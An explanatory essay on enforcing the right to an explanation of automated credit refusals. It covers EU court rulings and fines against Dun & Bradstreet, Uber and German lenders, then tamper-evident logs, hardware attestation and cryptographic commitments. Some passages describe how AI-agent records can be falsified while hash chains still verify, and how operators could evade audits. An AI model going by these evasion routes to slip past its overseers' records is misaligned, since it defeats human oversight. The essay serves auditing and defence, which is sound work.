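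An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the GDPR by failing to give the woman it had scored "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by failing to justify adequately why it could not. The finding is relevant to deleted code because the court did not need to establish what the scoring software did.

CK won in court but still did not get her explanation. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* recounts that the City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the court's order, and that Dun & Bradstreet had provided only limited explanations. CK took the enforcement dispute to another court, which was unsure what the company had to do in practice and referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

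On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person assessed can understand which of her personal data it used and how, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

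The description must cover what the company actually applied, so the company breaches its duty if its explanation code produces a substituted or outdated reason. An algorithm is not itself an explanation, so a company could publish all its explanation code, unaltered, and still have to explain its decision to CK.

The suggestion about different data is also practical because it makes an explanation testable. For the refused loan, the approximate rule implies that the applicant would have reached the pass mark of 60 if she had used about 69% of her card limit instead of 85%. A regulator with access to the model can check this by resubmitting the application with only that figure changed, whereas an explanation such as "card balances too high" gives the regulator much less to check.

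The case also concerned trade secrets. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* comments on Section 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act, which excluded the right of access, as a rule, where access would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's protected data, must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

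This procedure is nearly as valuable to a regulator as the explanation itself, because a company can no longer keep its scoring method from everybody by calling it a secret. But the company still selects the documents it hands over. An official who receives a description of the January model must either trust that this was the model that scored CK or find another way to check.

In a circular of 11 March 2025, the Austrian Datenschutzbehörde (2025) alerted the trade body for financial service providers to the judgment, without waiting for another complaint.

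### What authorities and courts have imposed

Two German authorities have fined financial firms over unexplained refusals. In Berlin, a bank used an algorithm to reject a customer's online application for a credit card. He had a good credit record and a high regular income, so he asked why, but the bank gave him only general remarks about its scoring. He complained to the city's data protection authority, which fined the bank €300,000 (BlnBDI, *Computer sagt Nein*, 2023).

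A similar case in Hamburg led to a larger fine. A financial company had refused card applications from several customers with good credit, again without human involvement, and did not properly answer when they asked why. HmbBfDI fined it €492,000, which the company accepted. HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, adds that the case arose from complaints and that the company's answers were too general to follow. In the authority's view, a company must explain its system's criteria when it collects the data. If the applicant asks, it must also tell her which factors were decisive in her case.

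The company then worked with the authority to reword its refusals, aiming to make the decisions understandable without revealing legitimate secrets. The authority reduced the fine considerably for this cooperation.

In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, ordered both the firm that computed a credit score and the firm that used it to disclose information. The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft had rejected a customer based on a score from the credit agency KSV1870, and the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf in August 2024. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the authority found that KSV1870's calculation and transmission of the score was itself a prohibited automated decision, and it restricted the processing.

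Dutch judges have used a different tool, a penalty that grows by the day. Uber had told several drivers that it was deactivating their accounts because they had committed fraud, according to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*. The drivers lost substantial income and asked Uber for the data behind the decision. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted their requests, along with those of other drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola. The court also rejected trade secrets as grounds for withholding information relevant to an explanation, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, expected the rulings to have major consequences for the disputed right to an explanation.

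In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain the dismissals of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. ADCU, a drivers' union that backed the case, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge wondered whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business. But the court accepted Uber's explanation to a third driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). So the judges examined the content of the explanations, and Uber could meet the order when it tried.

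The largest penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, submitted to the French authority. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud and drivers with low customer ratings. According to the Dutch authority, the software also permanently removed some drivers with persistently low ratings. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

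The authority's main finding was that Uber had let software make these decisions without human involvement. Insufficient information to drivers was a further breach, so the whole sum should not be treated as the penalty for a missing explanation. Uber also disputes the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* adds that large fines on technology companies often shrink or disappear on appeal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) mentions a €10 million fine that the same authority imposed on Uber in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, which is a closer measure of the penalty for a missing explanation.

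In all of these cases, someone outside the company noticed the problem and complained or sued, and no authority found it on a routine inspection. The credit applicants who did so were unusual because they had independent reasons to find the refusal odd. CK had a good score, and the Berlin and Hamburg customers had good credit records. The applicant with a score of 52 and nearly full credit cards has no such reason, and would probably accept a vague letter as what she had expected.

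In every breach, the company had given either no reasons or reasons too vague to use. None of the authorities caught a company giving a specific, believable reason that was false. Few companies may do this, or such cases may seldom lead to complaints, and the enforcement record isn't enough to tell which.

### How large a fine has to be

Such fines deter operators only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a European lender saves €200,000 by dropping explanations and faces a €500,000 fine if an authority catches it. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is €50,000, and the lender comes out €150,000 ahead on average. At 40%, the expected fine equals the €200,000 saved, so complying is the cheaper choice only when the chance of being caught is above 40%.

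The same hypothetical saving can be compared with the maximum GDPR fine for breaches of people's rights, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Fine | Compliance pays if the chance of being caught exceeds |
|---|---|
| €300,000 (the Berlin bank) | 67% |
| €492,000 (the Hamburg company) | 41% |
| €10 million (Uber, December 2023) | 2% |
| €20 million (the GDPR maximum for smaller firms) | 1% |

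These percentages suggest that the German fines would deter a lender of this kind only if it expected to be caught about half the time or more, while a fine near the legal maximum could deter it even if authorities hardly ever caught anyone. They are not estimates for the companies named, whose savings, if any, are unknown.

The calculation is crude, but its errors partly offset each other. A fine is seldom the only cost. The Hamburg company also had to rebuild its process for answering customers, so it paid for explanations in the end. A company in its position may face legal fees and compensation claims too. But cases move slowly, and savings accumulate in the meantime. If the lender saves €200,000 a year and the fine arrives after five years, it has saved €1 million. A single €500,000 fine would then not deter it, even if detection were certain.

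Leniency also weakens deterrence, because a lender that expects a discount for cooperating will count on a smaller fine when deciding whether to comply. In return for leniency, Hamburg's authority got better letters for future applicants, which may well have helped them more than a larger fine would have.

Daily penalties do not depend on the chance of detection, because they begin after a court has identified the operator and the missing explanation. A saving of €200,000 a year is about €550 a day, so a penalty of €4,000 a day is more than seven times as much. The Dutch approach is therefore a strong remedy against a company that stays silent, but it does little about one that responds to the order with a plausible falsehood, unless the court can detect the falsehood.

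A lender is much more likely to be caught deleting explanations than replacing them with false ones. Once a few thousand applicants have letters that give no reasons, a 40% chance of being caught is plausible. If the letters give believable false reasons, the chance could be a small fraction of 1%, and the lender would comply only if it feared a fine in the tens of millions.

### Where the duty is hard to enforce

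Critics of the lawyers' answer say that regulators rarely look. Hamburg's record is consistent with this. HmbBfDI concluded 15 fine proceedings in the first nine months of 2025, across all data protection matters. Most concerned unlawful advertising or individual employees, such as police officers who had looked people up in official databases without a work reason. The authority singled out only one case about automated decisions, the card refusals.

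Cases can also take years. The CNIL received the French drivers' complaint in 2020, and the fine for automated decisions followed six years later, long after the drivers had lost the income.

A defender of the law can reply that complaints are a cheap and reasonable way to find missing explanations, since the people who lack them know it. Organisations such as noyb and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme make complaints more effective by collecting them and supplying lawyers. Other groups bring claims themselves instead of going to the regulator. In the Netherlands, the foundation WIE International has brought a collective claim against Uber, alleging that the software that sets drivers' pay and allocates rides makes prohibited automated decisions. Private claims add to the expected cost of a breach even where the authority has no staff to spare, but they also depend on someone suspecting that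 something is wrong.

Open models raise a separate difficulty because enforcement requires an identifiable defendant. Someone who removes the explanation code from a downloaded model and distributes the copy under a false name cannot be fined or sued unless they are identified. AB 316 applies to people who modified a system, but a plaintiff still has to find them. Most explanation requirements, however, bind the decision-maker, whom a rejected applicant can usually identify.

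Enforcement is harder when people know who made a decision but not that he used software. A landlord might run a downloaded model on his laptop to sort 40 applications for a flat, then tell 39 applicants that he chose someone else. They would have no reason to suspect that software was involved. The GDPR lets them ask whether he used automated decision-making, but he can say no. If there is no vendor, contract or invoice, an authority will find little evidence outside the laptop.

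Larger operators have the opposite problem, because the evidence may belong to somebody else. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor owes applicants reasons it may be unable to work out, and it cannot show an inspector a model it has never held. European law now addresses part of this problem. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency then has its own duty to explain. CK could therefore pursue Dun & Bradstreet instead of her phone company, and the Austrian authority could order disclosure from KSV1870 as well as from the energy supplier.

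Elsewhere a lender has to secure the evidence by contract, for instance by requiring the vendor to supply the main factors with each score and to keep old versions of the model. A lender that fails to do this is still liable for its letters, but holding it liable does not recover a version that the vendor has overwritten. Even complete records may be of limited use to an inspector if only the suspected firm has controlled them, because a lender willing to put a false reason in a letter can also put it in its log.

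## The argument that explanation records can be put out of reach of those they describe

Long before anyone worried about explaining AI, engineers had a remedy for logs that only the suspected firm controls. Under this remedy, the lender's programs and employees still produce decisions and reasons, but they can no longer change certain code, or any past record, without someone noticing. The code should be tamper-resistant (hard to alter without authorisation) and the records tamper-evident (any alteration leaves a trace that a checker will find).

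### A gateway for every letter

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its advisers feared that a user who could write programs would modify the operating system and disable its controls. The sceptic's complaint about explanation code is similar. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a remedy called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user is allowed to do.

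Anderson set three conditions for the monitor: no program may get around it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, an operating system of the day, failed all three. It suspended its memory checks for most of its own work on a user's behalf, testers had repeatedly broken into it, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check in full.

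For the refused loan, the equivalent is a gateway between the lender's software and the outside world. The model, the explanation method and the notice program run as before, then pass the finished letter to the gateway along with the application, the score and the list of factors. The gateway checks that the factors are there, stores everything in the log and only then releases the letter. If the explanation is missing, the gateway holds the letter and someone gets an alert.

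To meet Anderson's conditions, the gateway must hold the only password to the mailing firm's system and to the web page that shows applicants their results. Otherwise an engineer could send letters by another route. The gateway also needs its own machine and its own accounts. A change to its code should require approval from two people in different departments, neither of whom works on the lending software. Finally, it should do very little. A program of a few hundred lines is within reach of a human reviewer, and an inspector could use Wheeler's compiler check on it. (Anderson had already asked for compilers that were free of "trap doors", or whose output someone could verify independently, 12 years before Thompson published his lecture.)

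Anderson illustrated such permissions with a grid. One for the lender might look like this:

| Who or what | Model and explanation method | Gateway code | Log | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, AI maintenance agent | Change | No access | Read | No access |
| Compliance staff | Read | No access | Read | Draft the wording |
| Gateway | Receive the output | Run | Add entries | Release |
| Two officers acting together | Read | Change | Read | No access |

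Nobody in the grid can edit or delete a log entry.

This arrangement deals well with deletion and selective switch-off, because the gateway applies the same test to every case, whether the loan is for $12,000 or $20,000. It can also catch some substitutions. If the gateway has its own table matching each factor code to an approved sentence, it will block a letter that gives "time in present job" when the factor list begins with card use. If an engineer alters the explanation method itself, the gateway will not detect the change, because the factor list is already false when it arrives. To detect stale explanations, the gateway can compare the version number of the model that produced the score with the version that the explanation method tested. This works only if both programs report their versions accurately, and proving which model ran requires other tools.

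Anderson doubted that anyone could secure an existing system by adding controls to it, and the same doubt is reasonable about the "explainability layers" that companies now attach to old software. But he thought a narrow query service could be reasonably safe even on the flawed machines of 1972, as long as its users could only submit queries. A gateway that accepts only finished letters is a service of that kind.

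The harder problem is that the lender owns the gateway. The Air Force owned its computers and wanted protection from the users, but an explanation requirement may have to guard against the owner. The gateway protects well against one dishonest engineer, or an AI agent without a password for it, but the lender's directors could order the two officers to change it. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell whether the records have changed, even if everyone at the lender helps hide it.

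### From one hash to a published root

Suppose the lender decides 1,048,576 applications in a year, about one every 30 seconds, and the gateway writes one log entry for each. The number is 2²⁰, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file.

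A hash chain uses this to tie the entries together:

1. The gateway hashes entry 1 and stores the result, H1.
2. It joins H1 to entry 2, hashes the two together and stores H2.
3. It joins H2 to entry 3 and stores H3, and so on to the end of the year.

Each hash depends on every entry up to that point. If the applicant's refusal is entry 400,000 and an administrator months later changes the recorded main reason from card use to time in the job, anyone who recomputes the chain will get an H400,000 that differs from the stored one.

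The administrator can cover this up by recomputing that hash and all the later ones, 648,577 in total. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, and the chain is then consistent again. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges this weakness in its own chain. Someone with enough privileges can rewrite the entire table, and a checker will notice only by comparing it with a hash stored elsewhere.

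So the lender has to give an outsider a recent hash from time to time. With a plain chain, though, an applicant might need hundreds of thousands of other entries to connect hers to that hash and prove it was in the log. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

For example, in a log of eight decisions, A to H, the gateway hashes each decision, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four values: AB, CD, EF and GH. Repeating this gives ABCD and EFGH, and then a single value, the root. To prove that decision C is in the log, the lender gives the checker the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The checker hashes C herself, combines the result with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the result matches the published root, C is in the log exactly as she has it.

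With eight decisions, the proof takes three hashes, because eight is three 2s multiplied together. For 1,048,576 decisions it takes 20 hashes, which at 32 bytes each come to 640 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. Handing over the hashes of all the decisions instead would take more than 33 million bytes.

If the administrator now changes entry 400,000, its hash changes, and so do the 20 hashes above it, the last of which is the root. He can recompute all 21 almost instantly, but the new root will not match the one that a regulator, a court or a consumer group received months ago, which he cannot change. Cryptographers call this 32-byte root a commitment, because it fixes the log's contents without revealing them to the recipient.

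The root also changes whenever the lender adds a legitimate entry. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* therefore requires an untrusted logger to prove both that a given entry is still present and that the current log agrees with the earlier one. For the second proof, the lender supplies a few hashes showing that Tuesday's log begins with Monday's entries, unchanged. The outsiders have to ask for these proofs, because publishing a root doesn't deter tampering if no one checks records against it.

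The logging is fast enough. Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second, so their system could log the lender's whole year in ten minutes. *Right to History* (2026), which describes another design for recording the actions of AI agents, reports that Crosby and Wallach needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

If the lender publishes one root a day, an administrator can still rewrite that day's entries, about 2,900 of them, until the root is published. The lender could shorten this period by publishing every hour. For refusals, it could eliminate the period by printing each entry's hash in the letter, which would give the applicant evidence that nobody at the lender can take back.

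### Keys that do not work backwards

Some machines cannot send a root to an outsider every hour. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) considered devices that are often offline, such as an electronic wallet that contacts a bank only occasionally. They wanted to protect log entries written before an attacker took control of the device.

Their method gives each entry an authentication code, a short value that only someone with the right secret key can compute. The device shares its starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After writing an entry, it hashes the key to get the next one and permanently erases the old key. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500,000 finds the key for entry 500,001. He can compute all the later keys, but he cannot reverse the hash to recover an earlier one, so he cannot forge a code for an old entry.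 The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recompute every key and check the log. Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) formally defined the idea, provided proofs, and also applied it to access logs.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after the break-in, the attacker can make the device write anything. They also acknowledged that cryptography cannot stop anyone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion takes something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, while cryptography can only expose it the next time the device contacts the trusted machine. Cutting entries off the end is particularly tempting because the remaining entries still form a valid log. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* treats detecting such cuts as a basic requirement. A lender's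 simplest precaution is probably to send the regulator the number of entries along with each root.

Forward-secure keys work well in the sceptic's cases of the outside intruder and the AI agent that gains access halfway through the year. They are a poor defence against the lender itself, which may have kept a copy of the starting key and could use it to recompute every code. A published root doesn't have this weakness, because the lender has no secret that would let it change the copies other people already hold. Schneier and Kelsey noted that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine can just send each entry there as it is written. Most lenders have such a connection, so they need forward-secure keys less than a camera or a car does.

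### Certificate Transparency

The largest working system of this kind protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it checks a certificate stating that the site belongs to the bank. The certificate is issued by a certificate authority, usually a private company. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a valid certificate to an impostor.

Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. This structure makes it possible to prove that a certificate is in a log and that the log has shown everyone the same history. *Right to History* reports that this system protects billions of certificates. Anyone can search the logs, and in 2015 Google used them to discover that a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com that Google had never requested.

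Certificate Transparency shows that Merkle logs work at a far larger scale than any lender would need. The system also depends on browser makers and website owners, outsiders who have their own reasons to take part. Major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, so a certificate authority that skips the logs has nothing useful to sell. Website owners check the logs for certificates issued in their own names.

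Browsers can reject a website certificate that hasn't been publicly logged, but there is currently no similar check on loan refusal letters, and applicants are unlikely to check a hash themselves. A legislature could press lenders to log their explanations by treating a refusal without a log receipt as a refusal without reasons, which would put the lender in breach each time. A consumer group could then check receipts for people who sent in their letters. Loan files are also private, so the public could see only the log's root hashes, whereas anyone can read a logged certificate and judge whether it is genuine.

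### Flight recorders for AI agents

In 2026 several research groups applied these techniques to AI agents, which may take thousands of actions in one job. *NovaFabric (2026)* packages the record of an agent's run, signs it, adds a timestamp from an outside authority and enters it in a Merkle log. It claims no new cryptography and traces its methods to Haber and Stornetta's work on linked timestamps for documents.

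*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports tests of such a system. The system chains the entries, gathers them into Merkle trees and publishes the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. In tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. Each entry took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes. Publishing the roots would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries, based on transactions on a test network.

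At those rates, the lender's 1,048,576 decisions would need less than a minute of extra computing, about 540 megabytes of storage and about $24 in publication fees for the year. The larger demand is on staff, because two officers must review each change to the gateway and someone must answer its alerts. If the gateway breaks down, no letters go out until someone repairs it. A lender has 30 days to send a notice, so it can tolerate a short breakdown. The same design would be much more of a burden for a hospital or a fraud team that needs decisions within seconds.

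Agent Flight Recorder stores the action that the model proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran and what changed. It deliberately omits the model's written reasoning because, Bindschaedler and colleagues argue, this text varies between model versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. An operator could adopt the whole design and still have no record of why it refused anyone, unless it added a separate field for the reasons.

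### Entries that nobody wrote

Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that completeness is not one of their goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that every event does. This is a serious gap for explanation requirements, because a lender that wants to hide 500 embarrassing refusals does not need to break a hash chain if it can keep them out of the log.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a hash chain helps when the program writing a record falsifies it. They added a chain to the record kept by aider, a program that runs coding agents. In 14 runs they made aider leave out the model's reply, and in 14 others they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had altered the record after aider wrote it.

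Records can also have gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, another widely used program, rejected some of the model's replies, for instance because they contained several commands at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records looked complete but lacked commands that the model had issued. Dai and colleagues also reviewed sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. That finding relies on a language model's reading of the source code, but a model from a different company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found that none passed.

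Reading records more carefully does not reliably reveal alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies by majority vote, along with 10% of the untouched originals. Checking against a second record worked better. Separate software kept this record at the points where the agent program called the model and acted on its surroundings. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records, and 109 of 115 alterations in another set.

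Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, reaches the same conclusion by proof. Suppose a firm claims that every action of its agent followed a certain policy. One authenticated violation refutes the claim. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs a record from an independent writer that would have shown any violation. Signatures on the firm's own log cannot replace that record, however many there are. If the necessary record is missing, the auditor should report that the claim cannot be decided.

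Lenders' logs are easier to check than those of most users of AI agents, because other companies already keep records of lenders' activity. A US credit bureau records each time a lender requests someone's file, and an outside mailing firm has a count of the letters it posted. If the bureau shows 90,000 requests for loan applications in a month and the lender's log holds 88,000 decisions, the inspector can ask about the other 2,000. Some of those applicants will have withdrawn and others will still be waiting for a decision, so the difference is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove concealment.

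A second record also does little about an entry that was false when it was recorded. If the explanation method gives the wrong reason, the gateway will store it, the chain will seal it and the mailing firm will confirm that the letter went out. The log at least prevents the lender from later changing its account of what it told the applicant, which would help her in court if she can show by other means that the reason was false.

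### Who holds the roots, and who may ask for deletion

The value of a root depends on who holds it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes (2026)* points out that an append-only log run within the operator's own organisation may show tampering but still requires people to trust the operator. People must also trust the lender if it sends its roots to a subsidiary, or to an auditor that depends on its fees. A dishonest lender could also keep two logs and give one root to the regulator and a different one to a court, which the recipients would discover only if they compared their roots.

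Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. They accept that a timestamp service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for those that have. Lenders already have a regulator, so sending it a 32-byte root every day would probably be enough, with a copy to a second body in case the regulator loses its own. Neither arrangement preserves the underlying records. If the lender destroys the log, the roots prove that something existed, but the inspector cannot read it.

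Permanent records can also conflict with privacy law. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, and an operator should not keep personal data longer than it needs to. But removing an entry from a chain looks like tampering. *aiAuthZ* resolves this by encrypting the personal details and storing them separately from the hashes. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted details, marks the row and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, and the log still shows that a decision was made and what the outcome was.

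The remaining hash can still reveal the erased details. If an entry contained only card use in whole percentages, time in the job in whole months up to 480, and income in steps of $100 up to $20,000, there would be fewer than 10 million possible combinations. Someone who knew the format could hash them all within seconds and find the one that matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and to erase that number together with the personal details.

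Inspections raise a milder version of the same problem, because an inspector who wants to see three refusals does not need to read a million. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry under its own key, so the operator can release the keys to those three and keep the rest. The operator still chooses whether to release them, so the regulator depends on its legal powers to demand records.

### What the standards will require

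*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urged standards bodies to draw up audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI. Six years later, two standards on AI logging are well advanced but not final.

The draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and Zhao found it still at the final-draft stage in September 2026. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for formal comment in May 2026 and was awaiting approval by late September. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international text supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act, so a company that follows the finished standard can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. An older catalogue entry, iTeh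 Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international text. If that date holds, lenders will have less than six months before Article 12's logging duty applies to them.

The drafts would require much less than the engineers propose. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers log protection, storage, privacy and several kinds of event to record, such as hazards and substantial modifications, but none of its headings concerns the reasons for individual decisions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, reports that logs under the international draft include timestamps, component identifiers and detailed error information. It adds that each organisation's governance scheme determines who may read, write or delete logs. If the final text keeps that approach, a lender could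 follow the standard and still let its own administrators delete log entries.

A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is stricter about agents. Zhao quotes its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". But the draft is not binding and does not require a second, independent writer. Regulators who want either safeguard for explanation records will have to require it in their own rule or order.

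## The argument that operators can be made to prove which software ran

A tamper-evident log keeps whatever the lender's software writes to it, true or false. If an inspector reads in an unaltered log that the January model refused the applicant because of card use, she still has to take the lender's word that the January model made the decision and that the explanation method examined that same model. Engineers have several ways to provide evidence for both claims. The cheapest still relies on the lender's good faith at the last step, a better one relies on a chip maker, and the strongest relies mostly on mathematics.

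### Signed files

Code signing identifies an approved file. Suppose an auditor examines and approves the lender's model, explanation method and notice program. She hashes each file and signs the hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether a given file is one she approved. This also works for a neural network, even though nobody can interpret its numbers.

The auditor also needs to know that the executable she signs comes from the source code she read. With a reproducible build, the developer fixes the compiler version, settings and details such as timestamps, so that everyone who compiles the source gets the same file, bit for bit. Several people can then compile it separately and compare hashes. If they all used a compiler containing Thompson's malicious code, they would all get the same bad file, so at least one should use a different compiler, as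 in Wheeler's check.

The auditor's signature lets anyone who has the file check that she approved it, as long as she has kept her key secret, but it does not show that the lender runs that file. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in American elections. Many jurisdictions are required to use only certified voting software, but they have often run newer, uncertified versions to get an added function or a bug fix. This can happen without any dishonesty, and a lender whose approved explanation method runs slowly would be under similar pressure to replace it.

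### A signed statement from the hardware

Attestation is meant to show which software a machine is running. It begins with measured boot. When the lender's server starts, a small built-in program hashes the next program before handing control to it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the lender's own software. A security chip adds each new hash to a hash chain and keeps the latest value, so a program that loads later cannot remove the trace of an earlier one.

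To check the server remotely, a regulator sends it a random number. The chip signs this number and its accumulated value with a secret key the lender cannot extract. The regulator verifies the signature with the chip maker's public key, then compares the value with the one the approved software should produce. The random number prevents the lender from resending an old answer.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to let a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other test a model together. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. The developer supplies the encrypted model, and the auditor supplies encrypted test questions and the code that marks the answers. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result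 with a signed statement that includes hashes of the model and the test. A person who later uses the model in another enclave gets a signed statement with each reply, which links the reply to her question, the model and the model's test result.

A lender would also need a signature on each letter it sends. If the hardware certified only which software had started, the lender could start the approved software, leave it idle and send letters from a different program. A signature that covers the application, the decision and the reasons would rule this out, because the other program's letters would not have one.

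Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave that had only ordinary processors. It handled 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. At those rates, 500 tokens, enough for a decision and a page of reasons, would take about four and a half minutes and cost 3 cents. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with built-in enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. A conventional credit-scoring model is far smaller than any language model, so a lender could run one in an enclave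 today at little extra cost.

The regulator has to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon in this case, and trust that nobody has broken the hardware. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, and a lender that owns the machine is well placed to break one because it can work undisturbed for as long as it likes. Since the signed statement identifies the version of the enclave's software, regulators can at least stop accepting a version once someone discovers a flaw in it. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same job on enclaves from different makers, so that each party can choose which maker to trust. If the regulator insisted on matching statements from all of them, a lender would have to break every enclave to fake a result. But breaking any one of them could leak the model, which may matter a great deal to a lender but not to a regulator concerned only about false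 reasons.

### Committing to the rule before anyone applies

Kroll and colleagues, who include both computer scientists and lawyers, proposed a scheme that needs no special hardware. They worked it out for the US diversity visa lottery, which some applicants suspect the government of rigging. For the refused loan, it would go like this:

1. In December, the lender publishes A, a commitment to its decision rule, meaning the model and the pass mark of 60. It might do so in a newspaper or an official gazette.
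2. In February, the applicant applies. The lender computes B, a commitment to her inputs (85% card use, 14 months in the job, $3,200 a month), and C, a commitment to the result (a score of 52 and a refusal).
3. The lender gives her B, C and a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the result in C.
4. If she challenges the refusal, a court can order the lender to reveal the rule, the inputs and the result, and check that they match the commitments.

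To open a commitment later, the lender reveals the file and the random number it hashed with the file. With commitments alone, however, the lender could commit to a meaningless file in December and refuse to open the commitment when asked. A court could then assume the worst, but it would not know what the lender had done. The proof in step 3 makes that situation much less likely, because the lender can produce the proof only if the three commitments contain what they should.

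A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. Kroll and colleagues give the textbook example of two millionaires who want the richer one to pay for lunch. Such a proof lets them find out who is richer without either learning how much the other has.

The usual methods for checking a long calculation with a short proof rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. In simplified form, the lender encodes the calculation in polynomials that satisfy a certain equation everywhere if every step is right, but at only a few points if any step is wrong. The lender commits to the polynomials before the checker picks a point at random and tests the equation there. If the degree is one million and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a wrong calculation passes less than once in 10³¹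 attempts. Both sides can instead derive the point from a hash of the commitment, which the lender cannot usefully control, so nobody has to be present to pick it. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials keep the test from revealing anything about the model.

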